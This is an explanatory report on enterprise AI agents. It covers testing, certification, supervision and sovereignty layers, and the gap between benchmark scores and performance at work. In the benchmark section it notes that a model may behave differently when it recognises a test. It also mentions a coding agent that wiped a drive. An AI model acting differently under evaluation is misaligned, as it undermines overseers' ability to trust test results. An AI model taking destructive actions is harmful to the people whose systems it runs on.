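# Sovereign infrastructure for enterprise AI agents: testing, certification and supervision alongside human teams

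## AI agents at work and the systems a company needs around them

An AI agent is an AI model that is connected to software tools and chooses and carries out a series of actions to reach a goal it has been given. Companies use agents to answer customers, change program code and pay bills, work that employees used to do. Agents can make mistakes, such as paying the wrong bill, so a company needs tests before they start work, evidence that outsiders can rely on, and people and software that can stop them. This infrastructure is sovereign when the company, rather than its suppliers, has practical control over both it and the agents.

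### One invoice from start to finish

A finance team might receive 10,000 supplier invoices a month and have an agent process them. One invoice, for 40 pump seals at $52 each, arrives by email as a PDF. The agent extracts the supplier's name, invoice number, quantity, price and bank account, then looks for the matching purchase order in the accounting system. If the supplier left off the order number, a simple invoice program would stop with an error. The agent can instead search by supplier and date, find an open order for 40 pump seals, and confirm in the warehouse records that all 40 arrived.

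But the order gives a price of $50. The company's payment policy lets the agent accept price differences of up to 2 percent, and this one is 4 percent. So the agent refers the case to a clerk, attaching both documents and a sentence explaining the discrepancy. If the price had matched, the agent would have entered the invoice in the ledger and scheduled the payment itself.

This is an agent because the model picks the next step. LangChain, which sells software for building agents, uses much the same definition in its *State of AI Agents*, where a language model must decide the control flow, meaning the order in which the program's steps run. Some products on the market would not meet this definition. The consultancy Deloitte describes vendors putting the name "agent" on automation they already sold, a practice known as agent washing.

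The model only produces text. The scaffold is the software that holds the model's instructions, tools and memory and runs its loop of actions. At each turn, the scaffold sends the model the instructions and a record of the steps so far. The model replies with a request, such as listing a supplier's open orders. The scaffold runs that request against the accounting system, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or the scaffold reaches a limit on steps. The tools are the functions the scaffold can call, such as searching orders or posting a payment, and the data are everything those functions can access.

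### Who answers for which part

The developer of the model is responsible for its general behaviour and for warning customers before changing or withdrawing it. The vendor of the agent is responsible for the scaffold, which means making sure that its instructions are sound and that a request to search orders actually searches them. The deployer, the company that puts the agent to work, supplies the data and the payment policy and decides which tools the agent may use. It is also responsible for the result, since a supplier who has waited two months for payment will call the deployer's finance team rather than the model's developer. One company can hold two of these roles, as when a deployer writes its own scaffold and so is also the vendor.

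Companies that deploy AI differ in who they hold responsible for it. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Q2 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026) asked leaders of large US companies who was accountable for decisions that AI informs or executes. Of those leaders, 34 percent said a named senior executive, 32 percent said the chief executive or executive committee, and 10 percent said a central AI governance or risk committee. Only 14 percent said the head of a business unit, although someone in the business unit would be the first to notice a wrong payment.

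### How far companies have deployed agents

Published figures for agents in production range from about 11 percent to 57 percent. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) lists others as low as 2 percent and attributes the spread to how each survey defined "production". The 57 percent comes from LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, and the 11 percent from a 2025 survey that Deloitte cites in an article on agent strategy. Newer surveys mostly fall in between. They include KPMG's, one by McKinsey, reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken et al., 2026), and another by Deloitte, summarised in News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026).

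| Survey | Who answered | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain, Nov–Dec 2025 | 1,340 people in a public survey; 63% in technology, 49% at firms with under 100 staff | Agents running in production | 57% |
| Deloitte, 2025 | No sample size given | Agents in active use in production | 11% |
| KPMG, Apr–May 2026 | 204 leaders of US companies with revenue of $1 billion or more | "Deployment", including multi-agent systems still in development | 53% |
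| Tinkoff and colleagues, May–June 2026 | 1,719 people in 97 countries, weighted by national GDP | "Scaling" agents in at least one business function | 40% of companies above $1 billion in revenue, 22% of smaller ones |
| Deloitte, Apr–June 2026, in News Anyway | 501 senior US leaders | Scaled, coordinated use of several agents | 15% |

LangChain's customers build agents, and such people were probably the most likely to answer its survey. A single live agent was also enough for a respondent to answer yes. Deloitte's 11 percent reflects a much stricter standard. A further 14 percent of those organisations had agents ready to deploy and 38 percent were running pilots, so if the answers did not overlap, a looser question that counted all three groups would have produced 63 percent. Deloitte cites that survey as not yet published, which makes the 11 percent weak evidence.

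KPMG's 53 percent matches the sum of three answers: 29 percent scaling agents across functions, 18 percent orchestrating several agents across workflows, and 6 percent developing or implementing multi-agent systems. The figure was 11 percent in early 2025, according to CIO Dive, and 62 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to *AI Agents Enterprise Adoption Hits 62%, KPMG Survey* (Blake, 2026). The upward trend is hard to doubt, but the quarterly changes are less certain, because even a perfectly random sample of 204 would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

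McKinsey defines an agent more strictly, as a system that can plan and execute several steps of a workflow autonomously. It also asked about each business function separately. Although 40 percent of large companies were scaling agents somewhere, the share across companies of all sizes did not exceed about 12 percent in any single function. A company can therefore count as scaling agents even if its finance department uses none. Deloitte's 15 percent comes from a sample limited to organisations that were already at least piloting agents, so the share among all companies must be lower.

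Anthropic's *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026* also gives a figure of 57, for organisations that use agents on multi-stage workflows. The match with LangChain's result is a coincidence and does not confirm it, because the two figures answer different questions.

None of these samples represents companies in general. Official statistics come closer, though most of them cover AI of any kind. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18 percent of firms were using AI, based on a US Census Bureau survey that about 117,000 businesses answered, roughly a tenth of those asked. It also reports a figure of 32 percent when firms are weighted by employment, so that big employers count for more. Another employment-weighted survey, included in a Federal Reserve comparison (2026), puts the figure at 78 percent. The UK's Office for National Statistics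 (ONS) attributes such gaps partly to who answers, since surveys that ask executives whether their firm uses AI anywhere give higher figures than surveys of direct use by workers or particular functions.

The census measure puts AI use at 18 percent of US firms, so at most 18 percent use agents, and the true share may be far smaller. In Britain, a government survey of 3,500 businesses in early 2025, which Technopolis Group helped conduct, found that 16 percent used AI. Aktagon's *UK AI Adoption Research* (2026) puts agent use at 7 percent, apparently of the businesses using AI, which would be about 1 percent of all businesses.

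Having an agent in production also reveals little about how much it does alone. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which drew on 306 survey responses and 20 interviews with development teams, found that teams with working agents kept them deliberately simple and limited the number of steps an agent could take by itself. Organisations may even have become less willing to let agents do more alone. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports a survey by the news site VentureBeat of organisations with autonomous agents. In August 2026, 56 percent let some changes to live systems through on automated test results alone, or were preparing to within a year, down from 75 percent in July. Differences in who answered probably explain part of the drop, but there are good technical reasons for the hesitation.

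### Why ordinary software testing is not enough

A company testing an AI agent can't count on the conditions that normally hold for ordinary software. A programmer tests ordinary software by writing down an input and the expected output. The program normally takes the same path every time, the test can run on throwaway data, and a pass remains valid until somebody changes the code.

IBM's guide to agent testing explains that a language model works with probabilities, so similar requests can lead to different sequences of tool calls. The invoice agent might check the warehouse record before posting a payment on Monday, then skip the check on Tuesday and still get the right answer because the goods did arrive. A test that covers only the answer passes both runs. Early mistakes can also stay hidden for a long time. If the agent misreads invoice 1047 as 1041, every later step may go through smoothly.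 But if the supplier sends a second copy and the agent reads the number correctly, it finds no payment against 1047 and pays again. At 10,000 invoices a month, an error in one case out of 200 means 50 wrong cases.

The agent's actions also have real consequences. Posting a payment moves money, so the team cannot test the agent on its live ledger and has to build a simulated one with plausible suppliers and messy records. Mistakes can be hard to reverse. Solozobov opens *DEMM-Bench* with a case from December 2025 in which Antigravity, a coding agent, wiped a drive. Solozobov points out that after such an event, an investigator still has to establish who acted, under what authority and on what basis, and that ordinary activity logs may not contain this information.

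Many companies that deploy agents rent the model over the internet, and its developer can update or retire it on its own schedule. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, based on monitoring data from more than a thousand of the software company's customers, warns that a change of model, instructions or document search can shift failure rates with no obvious change in the code. For the finance team, a test from March is evidence only about the model used in March. A new version released in June might treat an ambiguous discount differently, even if nobody in the company has changed anything.

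### Testing, certifying, supervising and keeping control

The infrastructure around an agent therefore has four jobs. Testing measures how well the agent does this company's work, within the written limits of its job, before it handles real money. The finance team can run the agent several times on past invoices whose correct outcomes the team knows, and compare the results with a pass mark set beforehand. A benchmark is a fixed, shared set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models or agents. It can help with a shortlist, but a public benchmark will not contain this company's suppliers or its 2 percent rule. Many teams skip testing. In LangChain's survey, 89 percent had some means of observing what their agents did, but only 52 percent ran offline evaluations on test sets.

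In certification, a named body states that an agent or an organisation met a given standard at a given time, so that people outside the team, such as an auditor or a large customer, can rely on a test without repeating it. Governments have begun to see this as an industry worth funding. Sovereign AI's *Request for Founders*, a call for start-ups from a UK government fund, describes testing, monitoring and proof as the condition for deploying any AI system at scale.

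Supervision begins when the agent starts work. Software checks each payment before it takes effect and records each step, and people handle the cases that the agent refers to them. They also need to review some of the cases it did not refer, because an agent can misread an invoice without detecting the error. Among the large companies in KPMG's survey, the most popular way of limiting risk, at 52 percent, was to have a person validate the agent's outputs without overseeing every action.

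Sovereignty is the deployer's practical power to decide where its agents run, who can access its data and which model it uses, and to carry on if a supplier withdraws. Supervision, testing and certification depend on it. A finance team that cannot read its agent's records can do little to supervise it, and if the team cannot keep the model version fixed, its test results and certificates will go out of date without notice. Companies seem more aware of this than prepared for it. Sostav's Russian-language report *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека* describes a survey of more than 1,300 executives in 25 countries by the IT services company Tata Consultancy Services. For 90 percent, the freedom to work with different models and providers mattered in investment decisions, but only 7 percent had a company-wide plan for staying in operation through a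 change of AI provider.

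## What a company must control for its agent infrastructure to be sovereign

Most companies control only part of what their agents depend on, so whether their infrastructure is sovereign depends on which part is being considered. For example, a finance team in Germany might keep its invoices in a Frankfurt data centre, rent the space from an American-owned cloud provider, send each invoice to a model that runs in Virginia, and store the agent's records in a vendor's web console.

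Vendors and governments split sovereignty into layers, but they don't all use the same ones. IBM's *Think 2026* (2026), which announced the general release of the company's Sovereign Core software, lists operations, data, technology and AI. The European Commission's *Sovereign cloud framework explained* (2026) describes a scheme that scores cloud providers on 48 criteria in eight groups, one of which is environmental sustainability. For a company that runs an agent, six layers matter most: the location of its data, the law that binds the operator, the computing hardware, the model weights, the agent's identity and permission system, and the company's own test cases and logs.

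### Six layers of control

According to IBM, discussion of digital sovereignty was for years mainly about where data sits. A company that controls location chooses the country and the data centres, which helps it comply with local data rules and keeps the machines out of a foreign government's physical reach. With an agent, the company must choose where the model runs as well as where the files are stored. If it stores its invoices at home but rents a model abroad, it still sends them out of the country when the agent processes them. The scaffold resends its record to the model at every turn, so a supplier's bank details might be sent ten times for one invoice.

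The location of data also does not determine who can order the operator to hand it over. Under the US CLOUD Act, American authorities can in some circumstances require American technology companies to disclose data. Digital Magazin's *Cloud* (2026) reports that a University of Cologne legal opinion for Germany's interior ministry concluded that this includes data in EU data centres. Control over jurisdiction means choosing an operator whose owners, headquarters and administrators are all subject to a legal system the company accepts. This protects against foreign orders to disclose data or cut off service, but the company's own government can still issue such orders. Encryption gives only partial protection. If the company alone holds the keys, the operator cannot read stored invoices, but a model normally has to work on readable text. Special hardware can shield that text during processing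 and provide evidence of what software ran.

The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act, in draft since June 2026, would grade cloud services for public bodies partly on these two layers. Level 1 requires only that data stay in European data centres, and the European Commission expects 70 percent of government data to need only this level. Level 2 rules out remote shutdown by non-EU states. Levels 3 and 4 also require EU-based staff and exclude providers under foreign control, according to ITPro's *New EU cloud sovereignty laws could lock British firms out*.

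Control over hardware means owning the machines, or having a contract for capacity that the operator cannot redirect to another customer. It protects against shortages and sudden price rises. Few companies can go further, because they don't make their own chips. Deutsche Telekom's factsheet *The Circle of Sovereignty* (2026) advertises its Industrial AI Cloud as offering the power of the largest cloud providers "without dependency", and names Nvidia's technology in the same line. Telekom built the Munich site with Nvidia, according to *Germany's first AI factory for industry goes into operation* (2026) by its subsidiary T-Systems. Customers there can avoid an American cloud operator but still depend on an American chipmaker. If Nvidia stopped selling to Europe, installed chips would keep working, so Telekom would notice the dependence when it needed repairs or more capacity.

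A company that rents a model can use it only as long as the developer offers it. AI Central's *What "Open-Weight AI" Means* mentions 60 days' notice as a risk for users of hosted models. With an open-weight model, the company holds the trained parameters and can run the same version for years, so no supplier update can invalidate its tests. The licence may still limit how the company uses the model. Alibaba allows anyone to make commercial use of a Qwen 3.8 model with 27 billion parameters but restricts commercial use of the version with 2.4 trillion, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), a Japanese report on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. The company also depends on the developer for any better successor and normally cannot inspect the training data.

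The identity and permission system identifies which agent is making a request and decides what it may do. A company controls this system when its own administrators issue and revoke the agent's credentials and write its rules. Sudeep Goswami of the software company Traefik Labs argues in an interview (Nashawaty, 2026, *AI governance shifts toward provable control*) that valid credentials do not show whether an agent may take a specific action at that moment. For instance, the invoice agent may need to post payments, but it has no reason to change a supplier's bank account. If an outside service makes these decisions, an outage there stops all payments, and an intruder at the vendor could give the agent more permissions. Even a company that runs the permission software itself needs security fixes from whoever wrote it.

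Test cases and logs are the cheapest layer to control. The finance team needs a few hundred past invoices with their correct outcomes, and complete records of what the agent did, in a format that other software can read. If a supplier withdraws, the team can run the same invoices through a replacement and compare the results within days. Without the test cases and logs, it has to start again. The logs hold the same bank details as the invoices, so their location and jurisdiction matter too. The logs may also have gaps that the company cannot fill. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* notes that some developers obscure their models' reasoning to stop rivals copying it. The logs then record the agent's actions, but not all the text that led to them.

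### Three arrangements for the invoice agent

The finance team could rent a foreign supplier's hosted model, put the agent in a regional "sovereign cloud", or run an open-weight model on the company's own machines.

| Layer | Foreign supplier's hosted model | Regional sovereign cloud | Open-weight model on own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data location | Invoice text goes to the supplier at every turn | Regional data centres, if the model runs there too | The company's premises |
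| Jurisdiction | The supplier's government can demand data | Regional law, if owners and staff are also regional | The company's own country |
| Hardware | The supplier's | The operator's, often with American chips | The company's, often with the same chips |
| Model weights | The supplier can change or retire the model | Depends on the model: the operator can host open weights or pass requests to an outside developer | The company keeps the file but depends on the developer for a successor |
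| Identity and permissions | The company's, if it runs its own scaffold | Often the operator's software, under the customer's rules | The company's |
| Test cases and logs | The company can keep copies; the supplier may keep some too | The company's, if it can export them | The company's |

Even a company that rents its model can control the last two layers by writing its own scaffold, checking permissions in its own software and keeping its own logs. If it cannot afford its own hardware, it can still make its supplier easy to replace.

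The regional cloud varies most because it depends heavily on the contract and the model. For example, SupplyOn, which sells procurement software, is building agents similar to the invoice agent to help buyers choose suppliers and evaluate bids. All the AI processing takes place in Telekom's Munich data centre, according to Deutsche Telekom's *T-Systems and SupplyOn Bring AI to Europe's Supply Chains*. That settles the location, but a buyer would still want to know which model SupplyOn uses and who can withdraw it.

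IBM's Sovereign Core is software for building such an environment, either in a company's own data centre or with a local provider. IBM says the customer operates the control plane, the software administrators use to configure everything else. Identities, encryption keys, logs and audit evidence stay inside a "sovereign boundary", which IBM defines as a perimeter under a single jurisdiction, free of outside control planes and foreign legal authority. Models and agents can run inside it without sending data to outside providers. But customers can also give their users access to selected external models, and a finance team that used one would send its invoices outside the boundary. The customer also needs support. In *Provable digital sovereignty*, Red Hat, the IBM subsidiary whose software Sovereign Core runs on, promises European customers round-the-clock help from engineers authorised to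 work in the EU, which reduces their dependence on IBM but doesn't end it.

Deutsche Telekom's *Agentic Hub* mainly manages permissions and records. Its product page describes a registry of approved agents, a log of past runs that customers can search and export, and a queue that holds high-risk actions until a person has reviewed them. Access is "default-deny" across the chain from user to agent to tool to model, so the hub blocks anything that no rule permits. In the finance team's case, a clerk might be allowed to start the invoice agent, but the agent would not be allowed to open payroll records.

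Deutsche Telekom said in its September launch statement, *Many AI agents, one command center* (2026), that it was introducing the hub. The product page shows prototype screens and gives the fourth quarter of 2026 as the target for general availability. Banco Sabadell, Spain's fourth-largest banking group, has agreed to use the hub, according to T-Systems' *Many AI agents, one command center* (2026). These are vendors' descriptions of their own products, and neither company's announcement includes a test in which a customer kept its agents running after cutting off the vendor.

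### Suppliers, governments and political disputes

Companies have reason to pay for control because of events that most finance departments would have found far-fetched a few years ago. In one, the US government told its contractors to stop using an American company's models.

The Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, wanted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to drop its bans on military use of the models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and in March 2026 the department designated it a supply-chain risk, the first American company to receive that label, according to Mondaq's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports that the department then ordered all Anthropic products removed from its systems within 180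 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department.

The department had invoked two statutes, and the courts split. In August a federal court in California threw out one designation, partly because it found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government did not have to show malice. The court found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory update it, and so could influence what it did. By that reasoning, almost any model developer could be designated. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

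Suppose a defence contractor runs its invoice agent on Claude. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises that contractors may have to find and report their uses of Anthropic's products in government work, and to stop if the defence department tells them to. Paying invoices is an administrative function outside the specific government work, and the firm says that whether these obligations extend to such functions depends on the case. If the contractor had to stop using Claude for invoices, it would need a second model that it had already tested and a scaffold that could run on either model; local data centres would not help.

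A Chinese open-weight model would replace one political risk with another. In late July 2026, less than a week after the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the White House hinted at barring American companies from using Chinese models, @IT reports. By the end of that week, 235 companies had signed a letter opposing restrictions on open models.

Pressure then came from China, whose government proposed on October 16 to add 23 AI technologies to its export-control list. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the draft would require developers to get a licence to export the weights of a large model that meets any of three tests: training took at least 10²⁶ calculations, it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or it ranks in the world's top ten on some measure. ChinaTalk knew of no Chinese model that had passed the training threshold, but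 four, including Kimi K3, had passed the parameter threshold. Exporters must register in advance while the draft is pending.

China's proposed export controls would exempt technology that is already public, and the commerce ministry has promised automatic licences for open-source development, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. A company that has already downloaded Kimi K3 could therefore keep using it, but could not count on receiving the next version. Deploying a covered model abroad would count as an export, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), but Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026) reports that the rules would not cover access to some AI services over the internet. So a company that rented a Chinese model might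 get new versions more easily than a company that hosted one itself.

Both disputes suggest that owning the current model matters less than being able to replace it. A downloaded model gives the company time to replace it.

### What control costs

A company that insists on holding its models' weights gives up some capability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on an index of benchmark results. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

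These lags grow by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out on November 4. Other measures give somewhat different results. Mozilla, the non-profit that makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, put the gap at 4.4 months in September, based on the length of task that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In November, Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese models' lag could grow to nine months, as American restrictions on chips tighten and American labs make their models harder to copy.

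A finance team with one server faces a larger gap than any of these, because the best open-weight models do not fit on it. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes. One common program for running models needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips to run it, and more for regular business traffic, while Mozilla's configuration lists 64 or more. On the index Mozilla used, the best model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below.

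How much this matters depends on the job. Matching invoices to orders is repetitive work with clear rules, and a model from earlier in the year may do it well enough. RedMonk judges that open-weight models became good enough for practical use between April and July 2026, depending on the standard used. The researcher Nathan Lambert predicts in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that open models will become more widely used for repetitive automation, including back-office work.

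The running costs are easier to estimate. Suppose that for each invoice the agent reads 50,000 tokens (short pieces of text), including everything the scaffold resends at each turn, and writes 3,000. At the prices in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly ranking of models, 10,000 invoices a month would cost about $1,300 with a hosted Kimi K3.1 Pro, $2,600 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $5,200 with Claude Fable 5.2. Discounts for repeated text would lower all three.

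Self-hosting replaces that bill with one that hardly depends on the number of invoices. Eight chips running for a whole month provide 5,840 chip-hours. To match the hosted Kimi's $1,300, each chip would have to cost about 22 cents an hour including electricity, a small fraction of what such chips rent for. The chips would also be idle most of the time, since 10,000 invoices a month require reading about 190 tokens and writing 11 per second on average. A company can narrow the difference by using a smaller model, such as Inkling-Small from the American company Thinking Machines, which can run on a single high-end chip. It can also share its machines among several departments.

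A company that hosts its own model must also pay for staff. It takes over responsibility for infrastructure, security, updates and compliance, as Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* points out. If one engineer costs $150,000 a year in total, that adds $12,500 a month, more than nine times the hosted Kimi bill. The company needs more than one engineer, because suppliers must still be paid when that person is on holiday.

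Self-hosting is hard to justify on cost for 10,000 invoices alone. It makes more sense for a company with many agents, or with data that cannot leave the company. Many large companies use both closed and open models. In the Mozilla report that Business Standard describes, 73 percent of large enterprises had adopted closed models and 57 percent used open ones, an overlap of at least 30 percent.

Moving existing software can cost more than running it in the new place. The think tank European Centre for International Political Economy estimated that the EU's draft law would cost €115 billion over ten years, against the Commission's upper estimate of €18 billion. It attributed 69 percent of the law's impact to redesigning and rewriting software, according to ITPro's *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims*. A trade body whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta paid for the study,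 so the total deserves suspicion. The point about rewriting is more persuasive, and is a reason for a company to avoid building an agent around one supplier's special features.

### The sovereign label and the reliable agent

Sceptics reply that "sovereign" is often just a sales label. Deliverance AI, a London start-up that runs agents inside customers' own environments, cites the reach of the CLOUD Act as a main reason to buy its product. The Next Web's *Deliverance AI exits stealth with £6m ARR* notes that not every product sold as sovereign protects data from foreign access. American cloud companies use the word too. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud keeps customers' data in Europe and separate from Amazon's other regions, but ITPro notes that American technology companies remain subject to the CLOUD Act.

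According to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026), the two members of the European Parliament steering the draft cloud law also say that the Commission's version risks "label shopping" and "sovereignty washing". They want accredited auditors to apply common EU standards. Irion and Zuzanna Warso go further in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), arguing that the proposal will probably preserve the status quo.

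The layers are still meaningful, even though the critics are right about the label, because a buyer can check most of them with a trial. For example, the finance team could block the vendor's access for a day and see whether the agent still processes invoices, whether administrators can still change its permissions, and whether the logs remain readable. The main thing this trial would miss is legal exposure, which the company needs a lawyer to assess.

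The more serious objection is that control does not make an agent reliable. A model that misreads invoice 1047 as 1041 will make the same mistake in Virginia, in Munich or on the company's own servers. Self-hosting may even increase errors if it means using a weaker model. RedMonk found that Claude Opus 5 ranked first and Kimi K3 tenth on the Vals Index, which tests agents on practical work. Closed models also invented facts less often.

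The United Arab Emirates plans to use agents on a scale that will make both problems hard to avoid. Its government aims to move 50 percent of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years, according to the official announcement, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. Sharjah24's *UAE targets 50% adoption of agentic AI across government by 2028* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the responsible minister described the target as half of federal operations, procedures and services. Neither statement includes a method for counting the 50 percent, and half of all services could be much more or much less than half of the work. The government will also judge ministers partly on how fast they adopt the technology, which gives them a reason to hurry.

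Open Innovation AI, which sells technology for the programme, argues in *Building a Sovereign Agentic Workforce* (2026) that an agent on uncontrolled third-party infrastructure "is not truly governed". It also treats testing as a separate requirement. With the UAE Cyber Security Council and Cisco, it has set up a national laboratory that checks models and agents against government policy before deployment. The company says that public models may comply 94 or 97 percent of the time, and that this is not enough for critical services. If the invoice agent followed the payment policy in 97 percent of cases, it would still break it 300 times a month, wherever it ran.

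## Why benchmark scores differ from performance at work

A benchmark score is usually the share of tasks that an agent passed. A finance team needs to know how many of its own 10,000 invoices the agent will handle in a way its clerks would accept. The two can differ for at least five reasons. Automatic graders check less than a colleague would, benchmark tasks are cleaner than real ones, and some of the answers may be in the model's training data. Real work also involves asking questions and following local habits, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Benchmark scores overstate an agent's performance at work more often than they understate it, but a faulty test can fail an agent that did the job correctly.

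### What automatic graders miss

If a test of the invoice agent checks only that the ledger shows the right supplier and amount, the agent could pass while charging the pump seals to the wrong department's budget. A clerk reviewing the entry would probably send it back.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measured this gap in programming in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems that people had reported to open-source software projects. An agent reads the report and changes the code, and an automatic grader then runs a set of tests. In a real project, a maintainer, one of the programmers in charge of the code, reads the change and decides whether to merge it into the main version.

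METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They judged 296 changes that agents had written for 95 of the problems. The agents ran on five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The automatic grader had passed 265 of the changes. METR included the other 31, which the grader had rejected, to see whether it was rejecting good work. It had done so on one of 27 problems, so METR assumed in its main analysis that maintainers would reject anything the grader rejected.

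The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, where they normally work, and METR did not tell them whether a person or an agent had written each one. Because reviewers can be inconsistent, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68 percent of these. METR counted a 68 percent acceptance rate as a score of 100 percent, so an agent with a 34 percent acceptance rate scored 50 percent.

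On this adjusted scale, merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the automatic scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes were wordy or ignored the project's coding standards. Others broke unrelated code or did not fix the reported problem, which the tests had failed to detect. When METR applied a more lenient standard, counting every change that maintainers rated more than 80 percent of the way to acceptable, the agents' scores were still about half of those from the automatic grader.

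The agents had only one attempt at each problem and could not revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer usually can. METR therefore does not claim that they were incapable of passing review, and expects better instructions to fix many of the faults. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human-written changes from their own projects, which would have raised the baseline and widened the gap. But METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which made the review more lenient towards the agents.

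People disagree about whether the gap is growing. METR found that automatic scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than merge rates, but calls this weak evidence. When it kept only the models that had been the best of their time, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, which was not statistically significant. The blog Entropic Thoughts argued that merge rates had not risen at all for over a year, because a flat line predicted the later results better than a rising one, but five models are too few to settle that. A commenter in the online discussion *Are LLMs not getting better?* objected that the data end just before a noticeable jump in quality with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

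Nobody appears to have repeated METR's study with models from 2026. The closest newer comparison involves freelance projects such as designing a ring or drawing a floor plan. In Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, people judged that GPT-5.5 had done 6.3 percent of the projects at least as well as a paid professional, and Claude Opus 4.8 had done 8.3 percent. The figures from an AI judge were 17.9 and 18.8 percent, even though the Center had calibrated it on earlier models, where it agreed with people. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so a company could use a similar one to compare agents, but not to estimate their pass rates.

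One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how the judge could make a mistake. The client wanted a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no textures. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in design software and inspect it, and current agents are poor at operating such software.

Many human reviewers also hesitate to accept code that passes the tests, for reasons beyond the code itself. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked programmers how willing they would be to accept a change that had passed all automatic checks without asking for further explanation. For refactoring (reorganising code without altering what it does), 146 were less willing if an AI had written the change, and 21 were more willing. For added tests, 81 were less willing and 39 more willing. *Plausible Is Not Enough*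 (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, suggests a reason. Reviewers wanted a clear statement of who was responsible for an AI-written change, and were more likely to withhold approval when they were unsure who that was.

Both surveys asked people what they would do rather than observing real reviews. Real rejections are also hard to interpret. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers who closed changes as low-quality AI work gave no reason in most cases, and that the reasons they did give ranged from failed builds to "looks AI to me". Prejudice against AI work can't explain METR's gap, because its maintainers did not know which changes came from agents. A company's employees usually will know, so an agent may need to do better work than a colleague to have it accepted as often.

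### Clean tasks and remembered answers

Benchmark designers need tasks with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. This tends to exclude the cases that take up most of a clerk's time, such as an invoice that covers parts of three orders, or one from a supplier that has just merged with another.

An agent's success rate can differ between a benchmark and work because the mix of cases differs, even if it handles each type of case equally well in both. For example, an agent that correctly handles 98 percent of clean invoices and 70 percent of messy ones would score 96.6 percent on a benchmark where 5 percent of invoices are messy. At a company where 25 percent are messy, it would get 91 percent right. With 10,000 invoices a month, it would make 900 errors instead of the 340 that the benchmark score would suggest.

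A model may also have seen the answers during training. SWE-bench Verified takes its problems from public projects, whose fixes anyone can read online, and developers train models on large amounts of internet text. A model that remembers a fix can pass without being able to solve a similar problem in a company's private code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* concludes that SWE-bench Verified no longer gives meaningful information about programming ability, because of this contamination and faults in the benchmark's design. METR's 24 points are probably in addition to any such inflation, because maintainers would presumably have accepted a remembered fix too.

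Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe the problem with a simple model. They write a score as

s = q + ξ + ε/B

where q is the model's true quality, ξ is systematic bias, such as inflation from remembered answers, ε is random error and B is the benchmark's validity. As B falls, the random error grows. B is a weighted sum over all the tasks, and each task contributes

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

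Here θ is the task's difficulty, c is the ability of the best current models, and z, between 0 and 1, is how far the task has leaked or developers have tuned their models to it. The function φ is highest when difficulty equals ability, so a task that every leading model can solve contributes little. A hard task that has leaked also contributes little. If z is 0.9, for example, the task keeps only a tenth of its value.

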